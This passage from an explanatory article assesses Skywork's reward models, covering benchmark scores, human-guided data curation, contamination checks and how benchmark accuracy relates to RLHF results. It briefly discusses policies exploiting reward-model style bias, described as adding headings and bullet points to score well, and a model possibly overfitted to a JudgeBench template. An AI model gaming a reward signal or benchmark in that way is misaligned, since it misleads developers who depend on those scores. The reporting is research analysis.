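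The gains are especially large on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more attractive formatting. The cleaned 27B model from 2024 scored 42.1 on these, worse than guessing, and the new Llama 8B model scored 86.5.

The best support for the hypothesis comes from comparing the two generations. The cleaned 8B model from 2024 averages 69.1, and the new model, with the same Llama 3.1 8B backbone and the same loss, averages 16.7 points higher. Some training settings also changed, but most of the rise presumably comes from the data.

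The backbone also matters a good deal. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same 26 million pairs, finished 6.5 points below Llama-3.1-8B. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang found this gap suspicious because Llama 3.1 is about a year older than Qwen3, and suggested that some benchmark contamination might come from an interaction between Llama and the preference data. Skywork also trained other backbones on the curated data, and Gemma 2 9B averaged 82.8. Since a backbone other than Llama also did well, a problem specific to Llama is somewhat less likely, but nobody has explained why Qwen3 lags.

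The panel of judges did better than any of the reward models on the two benchmarks with checkable answers, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, and worse than the 40M model on the rest. The panel was probably stronger than the judges that labelled the training data, since it includes GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which came out in August 2025, after the reward models. The reward model also takes far less compute to run, because it reads each answer only once.

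On an internal set of human preferences kept out of training, the Llama 8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The 1.7B model agreed only 71.0% of the time, although it scores nearly five points higher than GPT-4o on the public benchmarks. The public averages may therefore overstate the quality of at least the smallest models in the new series.

### How much the people added

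The team's ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method, suggested that the amount of data was not the main obstacle. In an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model beyond one trained on the seed data. But 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8B model to outperform the competing 70B model.

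A later experiment repeated the eight rounds of Stage 1 without human guidance, using only a reward model and LLM judges to filter the pairs. These were the average benchmark scores after the eighth round:

| Curation | Filtered pairs only | Filtered and flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | |
| Reward model and LLM judges | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Flipping labels added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. That fits the agreement figures, because flipping helps only when the filter can distinguish wrong labels from merely difficult ones. The version without people may also have had some indirect human help, because it worked on pairs the main pipeline had gathered and seems to have used that pipeline's reward models, which the team had selected using gold labels. If so, people contributed more than the gap suggests.

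In smaller tests of a single round, filtering new pairs with LLM judges alone raised the average by 0.1 point, which could easily be chance. Human filtering raised it 2.3 points above the seed model. Showing the judges similar gold examples improved the average by 0.9 points over unaided judges.

Another test, however, complicates the claim that human labels drive the gains. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the seed model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the machine-written briefs and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and chatbots. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before labelling, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real.

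People working alone therefore added about as little as language models working alone. The large gain came from people using language models, and the "human" side of the pipeline contains a lot of machine judgement. For factual, mathematical and coding pairs, Skywork had language models mark answers right or wrong in batches beforehand. The annotator then read the response in general terms and made the final decision. This may well be sensible, since few annotators can check a difficult proof unaided, but if the language models share a mistake, the gold label may be wrong too.

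The team also relabelled the gold pairs by different methods and checked how often the new labels matched the originals. On objective pairs, LLM judges alone matched 75% of the time, people without LLM tools 81%, and LLM judges with retrieved gold examples 93%. These figures are partly circular, because the original labels came from people using language models under the same protocol, and the retrieved examples came from the same gold set. A high match rate shows that the judges can reproduce the protocol's decisions, including any mistakes. The public benchmarks are a better test because other groups labelled them.

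### The cost of the gold labels

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, the labels would have cost about $8,000 to $84,000, excluding LLM judges and training.

The report's other figures are hard to reconcile with this estimate. It puts the number of fully human-verified pairs at "fewer than 500K" and human effort at a couple of percent of the final training pool, but 100,000 labels are about 0.4% of that pool's 26 million pairs. At 3,000 a week, 500,000 labels would take more than three years. The lower estimate seems more likely, and it would mean the method needs less human labour.

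Skywork's advice for others with a $50,000 budget also needs correcting. Skywork suggests 50,000 gold labels at $0.50 each and 500,000 silver labels at $0.05 each, which would use the whole budget. It then adds several million Stage 2 pairs at $0.01 each, and two million of those would cost another $20,000.

One author labelled pairs in the seed stage and others joined during Stage 1, all as unpaid volunteers. The authors had looked through test pairs from several benchmarks and noticed that one answer was usually clearly better. Even without copying anything, they could have unintentionally applied the benchmarks' standard for a good answer when labelling.

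Annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide, so the gold set, like the benchmarks, came to have clear winners.

### When people want different things

A single score is poorly suited to the pairs that remain contested. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the short answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the detailed one. A chatbot trained on that score would learn to give everyone short answers. Single scores also cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, since no three numbers satisfy all three inequalities.

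Skywork acknowledges both problems. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on superficial features such as text format. The pipeline handles this mostly by finding inconsistent labels and removing or correcting them, which works well for mistakes but can erase a legitimate minority view. Flipping those labels would even train the model on the opposite of what the minority chose. Skywork suggests personalised or context-dependent reward models as a remedy and leaves them to future work.

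### Checks for benchmark overlap

After the trouble with RewardBench in 2024, the team removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of any test item in the seven benchmarks. They reused Nathan Lambert's script but increased the run length from the seven words of the original check. The longer run reduces false alarms, but it also means that a prompt of twelve words or fewer can never trigger a match.

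A later check addressed this by searching the prompts and both answers for matching runs of 5 to 13 words. A large Qwen3 model then reviewed the matches to exclude common phrases, and Skywork reported that none of the newly flagged pairs was real contamination. That is surprising for tens of millions of public pairs, and the result depends on the reviewing model's judgement.

Wang independently tested for overfitting with JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions. Each prompt ends with an unusual instruction to repeat the final answer's letter five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which answer is correct, and scored the models again.

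| Model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024 Llama 8B, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 Llama 8B, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M model lost the equivalent of 21 questions and fell below the version trained without flipped pairs. Wang concluded that it was substantially more overfitted to this template than the others, and that deliberate gaming was possible but unproven. The test covers one part of one benchmark, but it is a good reason to prefer the model that scored 85.8 to the one that scored 88.6. The main Llama model's score dropped no more than those of the 2024 models, so this test gives no sign that its lead comes from the template.

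The training data would allow a much more direct check. According to the report, the licences of the source datasets permit redistribution, and the team keeps files of the licence terms and attributions. But in July 2025 Wang noted that Skywork had not released SynPref-40M and had no plans to. In April 2026 Skywork's GitHub page still listed the eight models and no dataset.

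## What reward-model benchmarks measure, and how others have used the Skywork models

Nearly every score quoted so far for the Skywork models measures how accurately they rank pre-written answers. Researchers disagree about how well that accuracy predicts results when a reward model is used to train a chatbot or choose among its answers.

Nobody can check a reward model against the true reward, because nobody has a formula for what people want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual substitute, which is to train a policy against the reward model and then judge the policy's answers. This is expensive and noisy, and the result depends on many training choices. By contrast, running RewardBench 2 on a typical 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight minutes.

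*RewardBench* (2024) presented its test set mainly as a way to learn about reward models' values and weaknesses, such as a tendency to prefer refusals. It did not establish that training with a higher-scoring reward model produces a better chatbot.

### Best-of-N and RLHF give different answers

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with performance in both uses. For best-of-N, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a modest chatbot, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven tests of math, coding, knowledge and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Stronger chatbots got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference, so the 0.87 figure applies when better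 selection can substantially improve results.

For RLHF, they used 17 reward models and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. "Matched" in the table means that the reward model came from the same Tulu family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
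|---|---|---|
| Nine matched models with decent scores | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three matched models with poor scores | 6.1, 21.9, 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two Tulu models trained only on Skywork's 2024 data | 65.6, 66.7 | 58.5, 57.0 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but among the nine decent ones, a higher score did not lead to a better policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The correlation across all 17 models is about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.2 without the worst model, which scored 6.1.

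The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at best-of-N, but PPO with it left the policy's score almost unchanged, at 54.5. The same chatbot wrote the answers in both experiments, so the reward model could evidently rank that chatbot's ordinary answers and presumably began to fail once training had changed them. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor result to the reward model and the policy coming from different model families. The result remained poor when they weakened the penalty on drift. It is still unclear why a mismatch between model families matters so much.

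The two reward models trained only on Skywork's data outscored most of the matched reward models but produced worse policies. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the PPO prompts, which came from the Tulu collection. Reward models trained on both collections did not have this problem, which fits their explanation, although two runs are limited evidence.

They advise developers to use a top model's recipe to train a reward model suited to their own policy, instead of downloading the top model itself. Developers can do that with the public 2024 Skywork data, but much less easily with V2, whose data Skywork has not released.

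### Why equal accuracy can lead to unequal policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, got around the missing true reward by inventing one. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true judge and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. For each of the 90 combinations they measured how often the copy agreed with the judge on RewardBench's answers. They also measured how much of the possible improvement survived when a policy trained against the copy:

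share kept = (score after training on the copy − starting score) / (score after training on the judge − starting score)

The judge assigns all the scores. If training on the judge would raise a policy's score from 1 to 3, and training on the copy raises it from 1 to 2.5, the share of the gain kept is 0.75.

Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh, but reward models of similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality. They ran PPO with no penalty for drift, so the policies could exploit errors more freely than usual.

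They also worked out what accuracy ought to imply if a reward model's score were the true score plus random error, both normally distributed. Let d be the share of a rise in the measured score that is real. Their equations then reduce to:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

At 75% accuracy, d is 0.5, so half of any apparent improvement is real. At 90%, d is about 0.9. If reward models behaved like this, developers could learn nearly everything they needed to know from accuracy.

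But some measured results were far from the predicted curve, probably because real errors follow patterns. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, a policy can learn to write them. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not whether a policy can exploit its errors. It also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, which PPO learns from. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that neglecting calibration in this way may help explain why benchmark scores and training results diverge.

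### The 2024 Skywork models in a test with human voters

The most damaging evidence against the first Skywork series comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), whose paper *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced the PPE benchmark. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model, and had people judge the results.

For each of 8,000 prompts, the chatbot wrote 16 answers. The answer the reward model ranked highest became the chosen answer, and one drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected answer. Frick and colleagues then trained the chatbot on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), which has no separate reinforcement-learning stage. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared answers without knowing which model had written them, casting 12,190 votes.

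This table sets the voters' verdict beside the RewardBench scores of seven of the reward models:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B (2024) | 93.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork 8B (2024) | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | about 92 | 1172 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 1189 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 1173 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 1200 |
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 1204 |
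| No further training | | 1178 |

The Arena scores have a margin of error of roughly ±10 points, so training with the Skywork models made no detectable difference. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.85. Seven models are too few to conclude that a high RewardBench score leads to worse results, but the table doesn't support choosing a reward model by its RewardBench rank.

The highest Arena scores, 1216 and 1209, went to chatbots trained with the two Athene reward models, which Frick and several co-authors had helped to build. The votes were blind, so their involvement doesn't invalidate the result. Frick and colleagues report a 77% correlation between PPE results and human votes, but they found their best measures by comparing many on the same nine reward models. The human votes in PPE and most of the training prompts also came from Chatbot Arena. The correlation would probably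 be weaker for a new set of reward models.

These studies conflict less than they appear to. Malik's and Wen's teams included deliberately damaged reward models, which almost any sensible benchmark can tell from good ones. Frick's team chose popular models that already scored well, so it did not test whether RewardBench can detect a bad one. A narrow range of scores would alone explain a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation could be chance, or the highest-scoring models may have learned preferences that fit RewardBench but not Arena's voters.

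### High scores and the pull of style

Skywork largely agreed with the critics in its 2025 report. It compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data, and much of that shared material came from Skywork itself.

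Its cleaned 27B model from 2024 is a good example. Despite its high RewardBench score, its results on RM-Bench depended heavily on how the answers looked:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, v0.2 (2024) | 94.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
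| V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones. The content is the same, so the drop from 88.9 to 42.1 measures how much style affects the model's scoring. A policy trained against such a model could raise its score by adding headings and bullet points, whether or not its facts were right.

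Other reward models had the same weakness. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 and found that even the best struggled to beat chance on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer. It also reports a strong correlation between its scores and the performance of trained policies. Resistance to style is worth having, but it doesn't seem to be enough to produce a better chatbot. InternLM2 20B scored best on such pairs among the earlier models in Skywork's comparison, yet in Frick's experiment the chatbot trained with it did no better than the two trained with Skywork models.

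The bias was largely gone from the V2 Llama model but not from the smallest V2 model, so the curated data did not remove it from every backbone.

### Skywork's own training experiment

Skywork also trained policies with its old and new reward models. It first trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then applied reinforcement learning with four different reward models. The scores below are averages over three tests of chat ability: MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard.

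| Training | Reward model's average on seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| RL with 2024 Skywork 8B, v0.2 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| RL with 2024 Skywork 27B, v0.2 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| RL with V2 Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| RL with V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The developer's own chat version | | 40.2 | 51.2 |

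Reward models with higher benchmark averages produced better policies in both columns. This is evidence that V2's improvement extends beyond ranking fixed answers, and some evidence that an average over seven benchmarks is more useful than RewardBench alone. The best V2 model worked well with Qwen despite being built on Llama, so a mismatch between model families does not always ruin training the way it did in Malik's experiment.

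Four reward models from one company are too few to settle the general question, however, and the table gives only one figure per policy, with no margin of error. Skywork also drew the training prompts from its own pool of preference data. It had trained V2 on far more of that pool than the 2024 models, which may have given V2 an advantage like the one Malik and colleagues found when prompts matched.

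The scoring is a larger problem, because language models judge all these chat tests and LLM judges also supplied many of V2's training labels. If both sets of judges favor, say, thorough and confident answers, a policy can learn to write such answers and score well without pleasing people more. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* raised a similar concern about human approval, that using the same signal for training and evaluation tends to make the failures of both coincide. Blind votes like those Frick and colleagues collected would test V2 much better.

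### The same reward model in other hands

In Skywork's table, training Llama with the 2024 8B reward model made the policy slightly worse. But Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used the same reward model, version 0.2, on the same Llama base and got large gains.

They were studying whether a chatbot gives better answers to open-ended requests if it writes out its reasoning first. The reward model scored only the final answer. They trained on about 7,500 real user requests with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For every chatbot that reasoned first, they trained another that answered directly.

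| Llama-3.1-8B policy | Chat average before RL | Chat average after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 7.1 | 32.1 |
| Reasons first | 11.5 | 35.4 |

Their chat average covers a different mix of tests, so these figures can't be compared directly with Skywork's. But both teams used the second version of Arena-Hard, where the score of the policy that answers directly rose from 5.1 to 16.3, while that of Skywork's policy fell from 3.1 to 1.6. The two projects used different fine-tuning examples and prompts, and these choices evidently matter as much as the reward model. The poor Llama result in Skywork's table is therefore weak evidence against its older model.

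The gains were mostly in chat and creative writing. The policy that answers directly improved only from 59.7 to 61.2 on a test of general knowledge, and it fell from 26.4 to 24.5 on a test of obscure facts. This is roughly what one would expect, since training on preferences can change how a model answers more easily than what it knows. LLM judges scored the chat tests here too, so this study has the same weakness as Skywork's.

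Bhaskar and colleagues said they chose the reward model for its strong results on benchmarks and in applications, and that having a strong one was instrumental. Benchmarks influence which models people use, regardless of their value as predictors.

### Derived models and later comparisons

Published work that builds on the models is better evidence of their use than Skywork's own download counts. Some developers modified the 2024 models directly. Nicolai Dorka's QRM-Gemma-2-27B, for example, predicts a range of possible scores instead of the original's single score. It scored 94.4 on RewardBench, level with Skywork's cleaned 27B model, but averaged 65.0 across Skywork's seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the Skywork model.

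Others used the data. INF-ORM drew on Skywork's 2024 dataset. *Think Twice* (2025) combined it with three other datasets to train a reward model that reasons before it judges. Malik and colleagues gave the data its most informative independent test by training reward models from the same backbones on Skywork's 80,000 pairs, on Tulu's 270,000, or on both:

| Backbone | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
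|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

In these RewardBench 2 averages, the Skywork data gave the higher score each time with less than a third as many pairs, which supports Liu and colleagues' claim that a small, selected collection can be enough. It was much worse for factuality, scoring 62.9 against 74.3 on the Tulu backbone. Combining the collections gave better results than using either one alone.

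The same team tested for a bias that ordinary benchmark scores would not reveal. They had reward models rank eight chatbots' answers to 977 prompts, and found that each reward model tended to rank answers from the model family it was built on slightly higher than other reward models did. The bias appeared with both Skywork's and Tulu's data. A developer who trains a Llama policy with a Llama-based Skywork model should probably expect some bias towards answers typical of Llama.

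Malik and colleagues rank V2 Llama-3.1-8B first on RewardBench 2 with 84.1, the score Skywork had reported. LMUnit, a model with 72 billion parameters, is second with 82.1. V2 led largely because it scored higher on following exact instructions (66.3 to LMUnit's 54.4). LMUnit did better than V2 when several answers were equally right (90.1 to 81.2), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than V2 in math (89.8 to 77.6). This ranking dates from 2025, so it doesn't show how V2 compares with the reward models of late 2026.

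Researchers still compare new reward models with the older series. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) includes the cleaned 2024 8B model among its baselines for a reward model that produces a distribution of scores, so that it can represent disagreement between people.

Published scores for the same model can vary, so small differences in such comparisons deserve little weight. *Think Twice* lists the original 27B model at 60.2 on RMB, while Skywork's report lists it at 69.5. The two papers' scores for the 8B model differ by no more than 0.1 point.
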